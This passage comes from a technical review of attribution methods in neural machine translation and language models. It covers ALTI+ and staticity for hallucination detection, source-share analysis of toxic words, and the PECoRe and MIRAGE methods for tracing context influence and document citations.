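They compared this with an experiment in which they provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word marker into the prefix of their German–English model. They counted a case as a hallucination if the BLEU score was at least 20 without the marker and at most 3 with it. The source share was much lower in those cases. They hypothesize that a prefix in a language with little training data disturbs the model in a similar way, but say this needs further research. The cause may be more ordinary, since Zulu and Xhosa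 build long words out of many parts, and the later pieces of a word depend heavily on the earlier ones in any language.

*Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation*, by Alastruey, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2024), applied ALTI+ to a text translation model and found that the source share fell early in training and then rose. Voita and colleagues had found the same pattern with relevance propagation. Because the two methods use quite different calculations, their agreement provides some reassurance about the shares.

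The study mainly examined models that translate speech directly into text in another language. If the encoder had already learned speech recognition, the source share rose from the start, without the initial fall. If it had not, the share took about 30,000 updates to stabilise instead of 6,000, and ended up lower. Alastruey and colleagues conclude that the decoder bypasses the encoder until the encoder's output becomes useful, and that by then the decoder relies too much on the prefix.

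The source share in the two better models settled at about 65 percent. To push a speech model without a pretrained encoder toward that share, the researchers changed each cross-attention block to combine 0.65 of the source information with 0.35 of the residual. English–German quality rose from 20.4 to 22.2 BLEU, almost matching the 22.4 of the model with the pretrained encoder. This doesn't establish 65 percent as the right total, because under the multiplication rule, taking 0.65 from the source in each of just three layers would leave the prefix with 0.35³, or about 4 percent.

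### A test on natural hallucinations

In 2022, Nuno Guerreiro, Elena Voita and André Martins built a dataset for studying natural hallucinations. They trained a Transformer base model on two thirds of a German–English news corpus and used it to translate the remaining 1.8 million sentences. They then used ten existing methods to pick out suspicious translations, and professional annotators labelled 3,415 of them. The annotators judged 323 to be hallucinations, 1,044 to contain less severe errors, and the rest to be correct.

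The annotators distinguished several kinds of hallucination. A fully detached translation has no support in the source, while a strongly detached one has a significant unsupported part. An oscillatory translation repeats words or phrases. On this dataset, none of the specialised detection methods of the time did better than sequence log-probability, the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its translation.

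In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested whether ALTI+ could do better. They ran it on the model that had produced the translations. For each output token, they added up the contributions of all the source tokens, then averaged these sums over the output. They treated translations with lower averages as more likely to be hallucinations.

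They compared this with four external models. COMET-QE estimates translation quality without a human reference. LASER and LaBSE turn sentences from different languages into vectors, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar vectors. XNLI checks whether the source and the translation imply each other.

The table gives two measures, both in percent. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that is not a hallucination, so random guessing scores 50. Precision at 90 percent recall is the proportion of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90 percent of all hallucinations.

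| Detector | Precision, fully detached | AUC, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations | AUC, all hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 70.3 | 98.5 | 25.9 | 91.7 |
| ALTI+ | 67.4 | 98.7 | 12.5 | 84.9 |
| XNLI | 60.4 | 98.7 | 24.1 | 90.9 |
| Sequence log-probability | 31.0 | 93.5 | 13.9 | 83.0 |
| LASER | 20.8 | 91.2 | 14.4 | 79.4 |
| COMET-QE | 6.0 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 70.2 |

In detecting fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ was more than twice as precise as log-probability and nearly as precise as LaBSE. It was also more precise than COMET (12.6 percent) and chrF (16.6 percent), even though both compare the translation with a human reference. This was the first good evidence that naturally occurring hallucinations have a low source share.

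For hallucinations of all kinds, ALTI+ was slightly less precise than log-probability. Neither figure is impressive, because flagging translations at random would give a precision of about 9.5 percent (323 hallucinations among 3,415 translations). LaBSE's 25.9 percent is clearly better, but it still means about three false alarms for every hallucination detected. The dataset contains only translations that already looked suspicious, and the full set of 1.8 million would include far more correct ones to flag by mistake.

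Dale and colleagues suggest averaging over the output tokens as a possible cause. For example, suppose the source share in a 20-token translation is 0.6 for normal tokens and 0.2 for hallucinated ones. If all 20 tokens are hallucinated, the average is 0.2, which is easy to spot. If only five are, the average is 0.5, which a good translation might also have if its wording is predictable. The distribution of scores fits this explanation. Strongly detached hallucinations fell into two groups, one that scored like full hallucinations and another that scored like ordinary errors, which ALTI+ could not separate from correct translations. Dale and colleagues did not check whether the first group contained a higher proportion of hallucinated words.

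### Replacing hallucinated translations

Once a system has flagged a translation, it can generate alternatives and choose a better one. Guerreiro and colleagues proposed this approach, called "detect-then-rewrite", and used COMET-QE to choose the translation. Dale and colleagues tried choosing with ALTI+ and LaBSE. They generated ten alternatives per sentence with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's neurons while it translates. Dropout worked better than the other methods they tried for producing varied translations.

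Three annotators then judged the results for 200 source sentences without knowing which method had chosen each translation. The sample was designed to resemble what a good detector would flag, so more than half of the original translations were hallucinations.

| Method of choosing | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 53% | 20% |
| ALTI+ | 22% | 49% |
| COMET-QE | 22% | 54% |
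| LaBSE | 16% | 56% |

ALTI+ removed as many hallucinations as COMET-QE without using an outside model, but LaBSE was significantly better than ALTI+ on both measures. Judging by automatic scores, ALTI+ seems good at avoiding the worst translations but poor at choosing among decent ones. When the original translation was correct, the one ALTI+ chose scored slightly lower. This makes sense, because a translation can draw heavily on the source and still be clumsy or wrong.

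The annotators did not judge alternatives picked at random, so some of the improvement may come from translating the sentence again, regardless of how the alternative is chosen.

ALTI+ is most useful for languages that no external model covers, because it needs only the translation model. LaBSE and COMET-QE need training data in both the source and target languages.

### Patterns within the source contributions

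Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, came to a different view of the source share. They tested three hypotheses about what happens inside a model when it hallucinates: that the source as a whole contributes little, as Voita and colleagues had proposed; that the contribution comes from only a few source words; and that it stays on the same source words from one output token to the next, when it should move through the sentence.

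They provoked hallucinations by altering the source instead of the prefix. Starting from 50,000 English–Chinese sentence pairs, they deleted characters, capitalised words or inserted a random token at the beginning. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if the original translation had been reasonable and the new one had almost nothing in common with it. This gave 2,200 pairs, each with one normal and one hallucinated translation. They measured contributions with the same version of relevance propagation as Voita and colleagues.

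The source share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1, which contradicts the first hypothesis. The results supported the other two. In hallucinations, fewer source tokens had a high contribution, and these were mostly at the beginning of the sentence, even when the misspelling or capital letter was elsewhere.

For the third hypothesis, they defined a measure called staticity. They cut the output into segments of *k* tokens, averaged the source contributions within each segment, and computed the cosine similarity (1 for identical proportions) between neighbouring segments. For example, if the contributions of a three-word source sentence change from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) as the model moves from the first word to the second, the similarity is about 0.26.

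Staticity was 3.2 standard deviations higher in repetitive hallucinations than in normal translations, and 2.2 higher in fluent hallucinations. When Xu and colleagues computed it from attention weights instead, the effect reversed for fluent hallucinations, which were less static than normal translations.

They then trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on about 1,000 of these artificial examples. Its inputs were staticity and the relative contributions of the first and last few source tokens, but not the balance between source and prefix. To test it on natural hallucinations, they had bilingual annotators label 408 English–Chinese translations of TED talks and 423 German–English translations of EU legislation.

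| Detector | AUC, German–English | AUC, English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using relevance propagation | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| The same without staticity | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| Classifier using attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| LASER | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| XLM-R, trained on artificial hallucinations | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| Translation model's own probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |

The classifier did best in both language pairs, and most of its accuracy depended on staticity. XLM-R, a large multilingual model, did almost as well on TED talks but failed on legal texts, which differed more from its training data.

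Hallucinations made up 27 and 45 percent of these test sets, far more than in normal use. Xu and colleagues therefore also translated 10,000 news sentences and inspected the 20 translations that each detector ranked as most likely to be hallucinations. Only 45 percent of the classifier's top 20 were hallucinations. Requiring the classifier and LASER to agree raised precision to 89 percent, but only on a handful of cases.

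The two studies are hard to compare, so they don't establish that Dale and colleagues used the wrong measure. The translation model's own probability did worse than chance on Xu and colleagues' German–English set but had an AUC of 83.0 on Guerreiro and colleagues' data. The hallucinations in the two sets must be quite different, or the studies computed the score differently. Xu and colleagues also tested the source share only on artificial hallucinations, and only with relevance propagation. Neither study measured both the source share and staticity on the same natural hallucinations, which would have allowed a direct comparison of the two measures.

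How each group provoked hallucinations may explain part of the disagreement. The source share fell when Voita and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues disturbed the prefix, and rose when Xu and colleagues disturbed the source. Perhaps unusual tokens increase the influence of whichever side contains them. If so, neither kind of experiment reliably shows what happens with normal input, and the evidence from Dale and colleagues on natural translations deserves more weight.

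More recent evidence also supports staticity. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) measured how far attention moves across the source between one output token and the next. In normal translations, attention moved quickly during roughly the first quarter of the output and then settled on specific words. In hallucinated ones, it was concentrated and nearly motionless from the first token. This measure also worked best on the most severe cases, with an AUC of 95.7 for fully unsupported translations, 67.2 for strongly unsupported ones and 56.8 for repetitions. Measuring movement instead of an average share evidently does not solve the problem of partial hallucinations.

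### Toxic words and the 40 percent threshold

Another way to avoid averaging is to look at single words. Researchers have done this with toxic words, such as insults and obscenities, that appear in a translation although the source contains none. Such a word could be a hallucination with no counterpart in the source, or a mistranslation of a source word. The source share should be low for a hallucination and higher for a mistranslation.

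*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) compares three translations, and the examples look convincing. The French version of "I love being chubby" contains a vulgar word with no counterpart in the source, which makes it a hallucination. In the Catalan version of "I'm a gangly child", the model mistranslated "gangly" as an insult. The third translation is correct. The source share was lowest for the hallucination, higher for the mistranslation and highest for the correct translation.

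They translated about 473,000 English sentences into 164 languages to look for the same difference in a much larger sample. They used a 3.3-billion-parameter version of the 200-language model that Meta introduced in *No Language Left Behind* (2022). The sentences came from templates that combine a description with a noun, such as "I am a disabled parent". They used word lists to identify toxic translations, which made up 0 to 5 percent of the output, depending on the language.

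They treated words with a source share below 40 percent as probable hallucinations. They chose this threshold because toxicity was particularly high in part of the range below it, and they did not check it against human judgements of hallucination. The threshold is also strange because the average source share of all translated words was 39.0 percent, which is already below it.

Among words that translated the descriptions, 54.4 percent of the toxic ones were below the threshold, but so were 45.2 percent of the harmless ones. The average source share was 40.1 percent for toxic words and 40.7 percent for harmless ones, a difference too small to be of much use for judging a particular word. The median share differed significantly between toxic and harmless translations in 84 percent of languages, but with so many sentences, even small differences can be statistically significant.

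Costa-jussà and colleagues did somewhat better by also checking whether the translation of a description changed when only the noun beside it changed. Translations that were both unstable in this way and below 40 percent made up 11.0 percent of the total and included 22.3 percent of the toxic ones. That is about twice the share expected by chance, but it still misses more than three quarters of the toxic translations. They rightly describe the signal as a way to explain toxicity rather than detect it.

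The source share may be more useful for choosing a remedy. *ReSeTOX* (2023) reduces toxicity by adjusting attention weights during translation, and it helped more where the source share was low. The correlation was −0.39 for low-resource languages but only −0.07 for high-resource ones. According to the paper, the method can correct a lack of attention to the source but not a wrong translation the model learned from its training data.

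### Hallucinations in translations by large language models

All these tests used dedicated encoder-decoder models. Large language models now do much of the same work but make different mistakes. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites earlier findings that their hallucinations are mostly translations into the wrong language, failed attempts to translate, and overgeneration (extra text that the source doesn't call for). It adds that this text may be only partly detached from the source, which makes it harder to detect.

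An average source share works poorly under these conditions. A translation into the wrong language may draw on every word of the source, so its source share need not be low. A correct translation followed by an invented sentence is a partial hallucination, which ALTI+ already had trouble detecting in 2022.

Recent detectors for these models mostly compare the source and the translation directly. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses BLASER 2.0-QE, which it describes as the state of the art. BLASER 2.0-QE rates how close a translation is in meaning to its source sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper collects translations that score badly and trains the language model to avoid producing similar ones. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) instead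 has a language model pick which of two candidate translations contains a hallucination, defined as output that the source does not entail.

Both approaches measure support, while the source share measures influence. Support has an advantage for detection, because a user mainly wants to know whether the translation is right. Influence is indirect evidence of that, though it can help explain how a mistake came about.

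There seems to be no published test of whether the source share can still compete on translations by large language models. ALTI+ would need changes before such a test, because a decoder-only model has no cross-attention. An analyst would also have to decide how to treat the instructions and any example translations in the prompt. For the older encoder-decoder models, ALTI+ remains a reasonable detector of fully detached translations, especially in languages that similarity models don't cover.

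The idea has spread to retrieval-augmented generation. *TPA* (2025) divides the probability of each generated token among seven sources: the question, the retrieved text, the earlier output, the current token, the initial embedding, the feed-forward layers and the final normalisation. It includes the feed-forward layers that ALTI+ omits, although it still uses attention weights to divide the attention layers' contribution among the first four sources. It then averages the contributions separately for each part of speech and gives the results to a classifier. For example, a low contribution from the retrieved text to the nouns often indicates a hallucination, which an average over the whole answer would tend to hide because it includes words such as "the" and "of".

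## PECoRe: which translated words depend on the preceding sentences

PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), which Sarti and colleagues published in 2023, first searches a translation for words that depend on the preceding sentences, then searches those sentences for the words that influenced them. The source share, even when measured for a single word, does not identify which earlier sentence or which word in it made a difference.

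### Why a translation needs earlier sentences

The English pronoun "it" has no grammatical gender, but its French equivalents do. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) gives the example "It feels great to finally see it", which follows a sentence about a river. French has a feminine word for river, "rivière", and a masculine one, "fleuve", so the second "it" should be "la" or "le" depending on which word the translator has already used. The model can't determine this from the English text alone, so it also needs its own earlier translation.

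A word's meaning can depend on context too. In "Hand me that bow", the French translation of "bow" is "arc" if the previous sentence was about shooting and "ruban" if it was about wrapping a present.

*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) looked for further cases by measurement instead of linguistic intuition. The study trained a small model for each of 14 target languages on TED talk transcripts and examined the words that became much more probable when the model had the preceding sentences. Besides pronouns and repeated terms, it found that context affected formality (French "tu" and "vous"), verb forms (Spanish has several past forms where English has one) and the translation of ellipsis. For instance, English can shorten "I don't know" to "I don't", but the Turkish translation has to include the verb "know".

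A model that receives earlier sentences may still ignore them. To measure how much it uses them, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, proposed conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI). This is the average, over a test set, of how much the context raises the log-probability of the reference translation:

$$\mathrm{CXMI} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{P(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}, C^{(i)})}{P(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)})}$$

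Both probabilities come from one model, trained with varying amounts of context, so the difference between them can't be due to differences between two separately trained models. In translation from English to German, most of the increase came from the sentence immediately before the current one, and earlier sentences added little. The model used earlier target sentences slightly more than earlier source sentences. Fernandes and colleagues also increased the influence of context by hiding random words of the current source sentence during training.

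CXMI gives one number for a whole test set. PECoRe needs a number for each word.

### Step one: finding the context-sensitive tokens

Sarti and colleagues illustrate the first step with a question about whether some people are at a hotel. With the preceding sentences, the model translates it as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", using the feminine "they". Without those sentences, it writes "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", with the masculine pronoun and a different word order, so comparing the two translations position by position would not be useful.

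PECoRe therefore keeps only the translation produced with context and force-decodes it without context. At every token it compares two probability distributions that have the same source sentence and the same target prefix, and differ only in whether the model has the context. After "Sont-", the distributions might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | With context, *p* | Without context, *q* |
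|---|---|---|
| elles | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| ils | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| other | 0.1 | 0.1 |

There are several ways to turn the two columns into one score. These are called contrastive metrics.

| Metric | Formula | Score for "elles" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | *p* − *q* | 0.50 |
| Likelihood ratio | *p* / (*p* + *q*) | 0.78 |
| P-CXMI (pointwise CXMI) | log(*p* / *q*) | 1.25 |
| KL divergence | Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*), over all tokens | 0.63 |

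With natural logarithms, log(0.7/0.2) is 1.25 and log(0.2/0.7) is −1.25, so the KL divergence is 0.7 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.63 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Sarti and colleagues write P-CXMI as −log(*p*/*q*), which would give "elles" a score of −1.25. The sign looks like a mistake, because *When Does Translation Require Context?*, which introduced the metric, defines it as −log(*q*/*p*), which gives +1.25. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) also interprets a positive CXMI as meaning that context made the output more probable. With the printed sign, the highest scores would go to words that context made less probable, and P-CXMI could hardly have performed as well as it did in the experiments.

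The likelihood ratio and P-CXMI both depend only on *p*/*q*, so they always rank tokens in the same order. They can differ only in where the cut-off falls.

Unlike the other three metrics, KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose "elles" has a probability of 0.5 in both runs, but the context moves 0.3 of the probability from one competing word to another. The other metrics show no change, while the KL divergence is above zero. KL divergence is also never negative, so it can flag a word that became less probable with context but was still the model's first choice.

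A selector then picks out the context-sensitive tokens. In the main experiments, these are the tokens that score at least one standard deviation above the average for their sentence. Sarti and colleagues call this selector naive, and it can flag a token that the context barely affected. For example, if nine tokens in a sentence have a KL divergence of 0.01 and the tenth has 0.03, it flags the tenth. This matters little in a test set where nearly every sentence contains a context-dependent word, but it could produce many false alarms in ordinary text.

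### Step two: finding the cues

The second step looks for each flagged token's contextual cues, the words in the context that influenced it. It uses contrastive attribution, which Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig introduced in 2022. Ordinary gradient attribution explains why a token got a high probability, and there are usually several reasons. "Elles" is probable after "Sont-" partly because French grammar calls for a pronoun there, whatever its gender. Contrastive attribution explains why the model gave "elles" a higher probability than "ils", which excludes the reasons the two words share.

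In Yin and Neubig's method the analyst supplies the alternative. PECoRe gets it from the model, by looking at what it would have predicted at that point without the context. The attribution score of a context token *c* is the size of a gradient,

$$a_c = \lVert \nabla_c \, f(p, q) \rVert$$

where *f* is either the probability difference or the KL divergence. The choice matters more than it may seem to. The run without context doesn't contain *c*, so *q* is a constant when one differentiates with respect to *c*. For the probability difference, this leaves only the gradient of *p*(elles). For the KL divergence it leaves

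$$\nabla_c D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}\, \nabla_c\, p_v$$

which in the hotel example is 1.25 × (∇*p*(elles) − ∇*p*(ils)). So the KL version really does contrast the two pronouns, without anyone having to name "ils" as the alternative.

However, taking the size of the gradient discards its direction, so a context word that made "ils" more likely can score as highly as one that made "elles" more likely.

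A second selector picks the context tokens with the highest scores. The final output is a list of pairs, each with a cue and the translated word it influenced. Sarti and colleagues also built a general version of the procedure into Inseq, an open-source toolkit for attribution in text-generating models, where it runs as a single command.

### Test data and models

Checking such pairs against human judgement requires translations in which annotators have marked both the context-sensitive word and its cues. The only such resource Sarti and colleagues knew of was SCAT, a set of English–French film and television subtitles that Yin and colleagues annotated in 2021. It covers only the translation of "it" and "they". Automatic rules had collected the examples, and some were wrong. In one sentence about a soccer ball that "hit your chest", the rules had matched the "it" inside "hit". In other examples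 the cue was in the same sentence, so the preceding sentences were not needed. Filtering and manual checks left 250 of the 1,000 test examples, which make up SCAT+.

The other test set is DiscEval-MT, which Rachel Bawden and colleagues wrote by hand in 2018. It has 200 examples of pronouns and 200 of lexical choice, such as choosing between two meanings of "bow". Two annotators marked the cues for PECoRe. They agreed on 97 percent of the cues for pronouns and 90 percent for lexical choice, probably helped by how short and simple the examples are.

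Sarti and colleagues tested three encoder-decoder models: a small and a large version of OpusMT, which translate between one pair of languages, and mBART-50, which translates from English into many. They fine-tuned all three on 242,000 English–French examples with up to four preceding sentences, then on 11,000 examples from SCAT. The models learned to translate the context and the current sentence together, so both the English context and its French translation could contain cues.

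OpusMT Large produced the right pronoun in 16 percent of SCAT+ examples before fine-tuning and 83 percent after. But the model could get a pronoun right without needing the context, so Sarti and colleagues also translated every example without context and counted those that were correct only with it.

| Test set (OpusMT Large) | Correct with context | Correct only with context |
|---|---|---|
| SCAT+ | 83% | 58% |
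| DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 68% | 31% |
| DiscEval-MT, lexical choice | 38% | 10% |

In the remaining 25 percent of SCAT+ examples, the model got the pronoun right with or without the preceding sentences. It tends to choose the masculine by default, which is often correct. These examples resemble the question about Germany's capital, which a model can answer without the passage. Attribution methods generally have trouble with such cases. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports lower scores for a passage when the model already has the same information in its weights.

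For this reason, Sarti and colleagues focused on the examples that were correct only with context. SCAT+ has about 145 of these, but the results for lexical choice come from only about 20.

### How well the results matched the annotations

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that the annotators had marked) with recall (the share of marked tokens that the method flagged).

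For the first step, the likelihood ratio and P-CXMI agreed well with the annotators on the examples that needed context. They did worse on the full test sets, especially for lexical choice. KL divergence performed as well as both or better, which suggests that changes in the probabilities of words the model did not choose also reflect the influence of context.

Sarti and colleagues also tried an aggregate measure, the share of the total gradient that falls on the context tokens. This measure, which is the same kind of quantity as the source share, identified context-sensitive words poorly. A plausible reason is that a token may draw on the context for its general topic, or just for the fact that a dialogue is going on, and still be the same without it. A pronoun may depend on a single context word and take everything else from the current sentence, so its share may be small.

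In step one, the method flagged "vous" and "toi" in several SCAT+ translations because the earlier French sentences had established a formal or informal tone. These words do depend on context, but the annotators had marked only gendered pronouns, so flagging them counted as an error in the F1 score, and the scores understate how well the metrics work.

To test the second step, Sarti and colleagues first gave the method the correct context-sensitive words and checked only whether it found the cues. They compared the two gradient versions with attention weights, either averaged over all heads or taken from the single head that agreed best with the annotations. Choosing the best head requires the annotations, so it is not an option in practice.

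They then ran the procedure end to end, using the words that step one had flagged. Agreement with the annotators fell, as expected, because step two can't find cues for a word that step one misses, and all the cues for a wrongly flagged word count as wrong. The drop was larger for pronouns than for lexical choice, although the models' fine-tuning data contained many pronouns. Sarti and colleagues conclude that the usual evaluations, which start from a word chosen in advance, may make models look more plausible than they are on familiar material.

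The best attention head's scores fell most in the end-to-end test, perhaps because a head that tracks pronouns may not track anything else. The gradient methods' scores fell least, but they varied a great deal from one example to the next. All methods found cues more easily in models that received the English context without its French translation.

### How a score became a clock time

Annotated test sets contain only the kinds of dependence that somebody anticipated. To look for others, Sarti and colleagues applied PECoRe to Flores-101, a translation benchmark that includes groups of three to five consecutive sentences. They used KL divergence in both steps and raised the threshold to two standard deviations.

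One passage about a sports tournament states that the games "kicked off at 10:00 am", and its next sentence describes South Africa's "comfortable 26-00 win against Zambia". When mBART-50 translated the second sentence by itself, it gave the score as "26", which is incomplete but harmless. With the earlier sentence, it wrote "26:00", in the same format as the kick-off time.

PECoRe takes the translation with "26:00" and force-decodes it without the context. Without the context, the model is less likely to write the score like a time, so the distribution shifts and step one flags the token. Step two then highlights "10:00" in the context. The model seems to have copied the format of the clock time when it translated the score. Consistency with earlier sentences is usually desirable in a translation, but here it produced an error that no test of pronouns would have caught.

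Context made other translations worse too. In a passage about the French Revolution, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. Without context, OpusMT Large correctly translated "they", which refers to the two royals, as the masculine "ils". With context, it used the feminine "elles", which PECoRe traced to the market women. In another passage, mBART-50 mistranslated "reindeer" as "renards" (foxes) in the first sentence. It repeated the error in the second sentence, although it translated the word correctly there without context.

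The example of the French king also shows that forced decoding leaves out indirect effects of the context. The participle has to be feminine after "elles", so "retournés" became "retournées". PECoRe doesn't flag the participle, because once "elles" is in the prefix, the feminine ending follows with or without the context. This keeps the output short and is a sensible way to separate direct from indirect influence, but the list of flagged words omits some of what the context changed.

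Sarti and colleagues chose these examples for discussion and did not count how many of the Flores-101 pairs made sense, so the examples are weak evidence of how often PECoRe is right on ordinary text.

### Plausible pairs and actual influence

PECoRe's two steps don't have equally good support as measures of influence. The first is an ablation. If "elles" falls from 0.7 to 0.2, then the context as a whole did influence it, whatever an annotator thinks. (Removing several sentences at once can have side effects, but these models had practised translating without context.)

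The second step relies on gradients and was tested only for agreement with annotators, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A direct test of faithfulness would be to change "10:00 am" to "ten in the morning" and see whether the colon disappears from the translated score. Sarti and colleagues did not report such tests, but they are open about measuring only plausibility, which is part of the method's name.

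The evidence is also narrow, because the annotations cover only two phenomena in one language pair, and the models had received extra training on one of those phenomena. It is still unknown whether PECoRe's cues would be as plausible for verb forms, ellipsis or Japanese honorifics.

### Earlier sentences in translation by large language models

Large language models have since replaced models like OpusMT for many translation tasks. They can take in whole documents, but it is less clear whether they use them well. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) tested nine open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama-2 and several models fine-tuned for translation. Each model first received the five preceding sentences with their translations, then sentences from an unrelated document instead.

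This made little difference to overall quality. For EuroLLM-9B, the best of the models, the English–German COMET score (an automatic estimate of translation quality) fell from 86.3 to 85.7. Most words don't need context, so losing it has little effect on an average over all of them.

Pronouns are a better test. The next table gives the percentage of German pronouns that matched the reference when the models translated freely. For the last column, Mohammed and Niculae replaced the noun that the pronoun refers to with one of another gender.

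| Model | No context | Correct context | Noun replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder-decoder, trained with context | 41.7 | 56.2 | 53.5 |
| ALMA 13B | 24.6 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 30.8 | 32.2 | 27.8 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 29.7 | 29.6 | 21.8 |

EuroLLM gained nothing from the context, and a tiny model trained on TED talks easily beat all the large ones. Mohammed and Niculae note that the large models performed at about the level of random guessing, which is 33.3 percent for three German pronouns. That comparison is a little unfair, because a model that translates freely can rephrase the sentence or put the correct pronoun elsewhere, and both count as wrong. The differences between the columns are more informative. Replacing the noun lowered accuracy by only 3 to 8 points, but accuracy should have collapsed if a model relied entirely on that noun. However, the articles around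 the noun may still have revealed the original gender.

They also measured attribution shares on 2,000 of these sentences, using ablation and ALTI-Logit, a successor to ALTI that traces the logit of a particular word. Of the five models, EuroLLM and TowerInstruct 7B translated best but gave the smallest share to the noun that determined the pronoun. TowerInstruct 7B gave the largest share to the context as a whole. This agrees with the PECoRe experiments, where a high total share for the context did not indicate that a word depended on it. Mohammed and Niculae recommend fine-tuning such models specifically to use the relevant parts of the context.

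A year later, Ataee and colleagues got far better results with stronger models. They tested 12 language models on DiscEval-MT by having them choose between a correct translation and a wrong one. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, chose correctly in 97 percent of the pronoun examples and 96 percent of the lexical choice examples. The best earlier systems they list reached 83 and 68 percent.

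These figures are evidence that context influenced the translations, even though nobody computed an attribution score. Each wrong translation in DiscEval-MT is the right one in a matching example with a different context, so a model that ignores the context can't get more than 50 percent of the examples right. GPT-4o's choices must therefore have depended on the preceding sentence in most cases. SCAT+ isn't balanced this way, so a model could get a quarter of its examples right by default.

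Still, the two studies don't show that the problem went away between 2024 and 2025. Choosing between two translations is easier than writing one, and the prompt told the models to look in the previous sentence for what the pronoun refers to. The reasoning prompt didn't always help, either. It lowered GPT-4's accuracy on pronouns from 94 percent to 88 percent. Ataee and colleagues also had the models write translations, but they scored whole sentences and did not count correct pronouns. DiscEval-MT has been public since 2018, so the models may have seen parts of it in training.

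Giving a model more text does not reliably improve its translations. In experiments for *DocHPLT* (2025), a dataset of translated documents, models fine-tuned on whole documents consistently did worse than models fine-tuned on ten-sentence chunks. On a second benchmark there was no clear trend, but in several cases models trained on shorter chunks or single sentences did better than models trained with more context. Fernandes and colleagues found in 2021 that context beyond one or two sentences added little, and this still seems largely true with longer inputs.

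None of these studies of large language models reports which translated words depended on the context, as PECoRe would.

### PECoRe outside translation

The two steps aren't specific to translation. Sarti and colleagues also tried PECoRe on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, which had to work out the age of a church in Groningen from a made-up story that said it was built in 1877. PECoRe correctly linked the "1877" in the answer to the date in the story. The model had used the right evidence but miscalculated the age as 143 years, an error that an attribution method can't detect.

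*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) uses PECoRe to filter passages before a model answers a question. It runs PECoRe on Phi-3-mini, a small language model, and selects text by its token scores. In 2024, Qi, Sarti and colleagues had already adapted PECoRe's two steps to retrieved documents with MIRAGE, a method that turns the pairs into citations.

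## MIRAGE: from influential tokens to document citations

PECoRe's list of word pairs is too detailed for a reader who only wants to know which document to open. MIRAGE (Model Internals-based RAG Explanations) is a method for answer attribution, which means naming the documents that support a generated statement. Qi and colleagues developed it as an alternative to the existing approaches of using an entailment classifier or having the model write its own citations.

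### Citations from a classifier and from the model itself

For each sentence of the answer, the first approach cites every document that the classifier labels as implying that sentence. Researchers often use TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model whose labels agree well with those of human annotators on English text.

TRUE uses no information about the model that wrote the answer. Suppose Documents 2 and 4 both give the year a bridge opened, and the model copied the year from Document 2. The classifier will cite both documents, although the model did not use Document 4.

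The classifier can also miss documents that did have an influence. If one document names the bridge's architect and another gives the architect's birthplace, neither by itself implies the sentence "The bridge's architect was born in Lyon", so a system that checks documents one at a time would leave it uncited.

In self-citation, the model is prompted to add markers such as [2] as it writes, so no second model is needed. A widely used prompt, which Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, calls for one to three documents per sentence. But the model generates a marker like any other token, usually after the claim it belongs to, so it may cite a document that fits the claim but did not influence it (post-rationalisation).

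Small models also tend not to follow the instruction. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from Reddit, Qi and colleagues found that Zephyr 7B left 54.5 percent of its sentences without a citation, and Llama 2 7B Chat did so for 62.4 percent.

Some systems write the answer first, then search for supporting documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, because the search plays no part in producing the answer.

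### From tokens to documents

MIRAGE takes a finished answer and uses KL divergence to find its context-sensitive tokens, as PECoRe does. Here the context is the documents. For each context-sensitive token, MIRAGE computes an attribution score for every token in the documents. It keeps the highest-scoring document tokens and cites all the documents they came from at the end of the sentence.

For example, a model might write "The museum opened in 1932 and has nine rooms", with "1932" and "nine" as the context-sensitive tokens. The three top-scoring tokens for "1932" might all be in Document 2, and those for "nine" in Documents 2 and 4. The sentence would then get the citations [2][4], because one influential token is enough to add a document.

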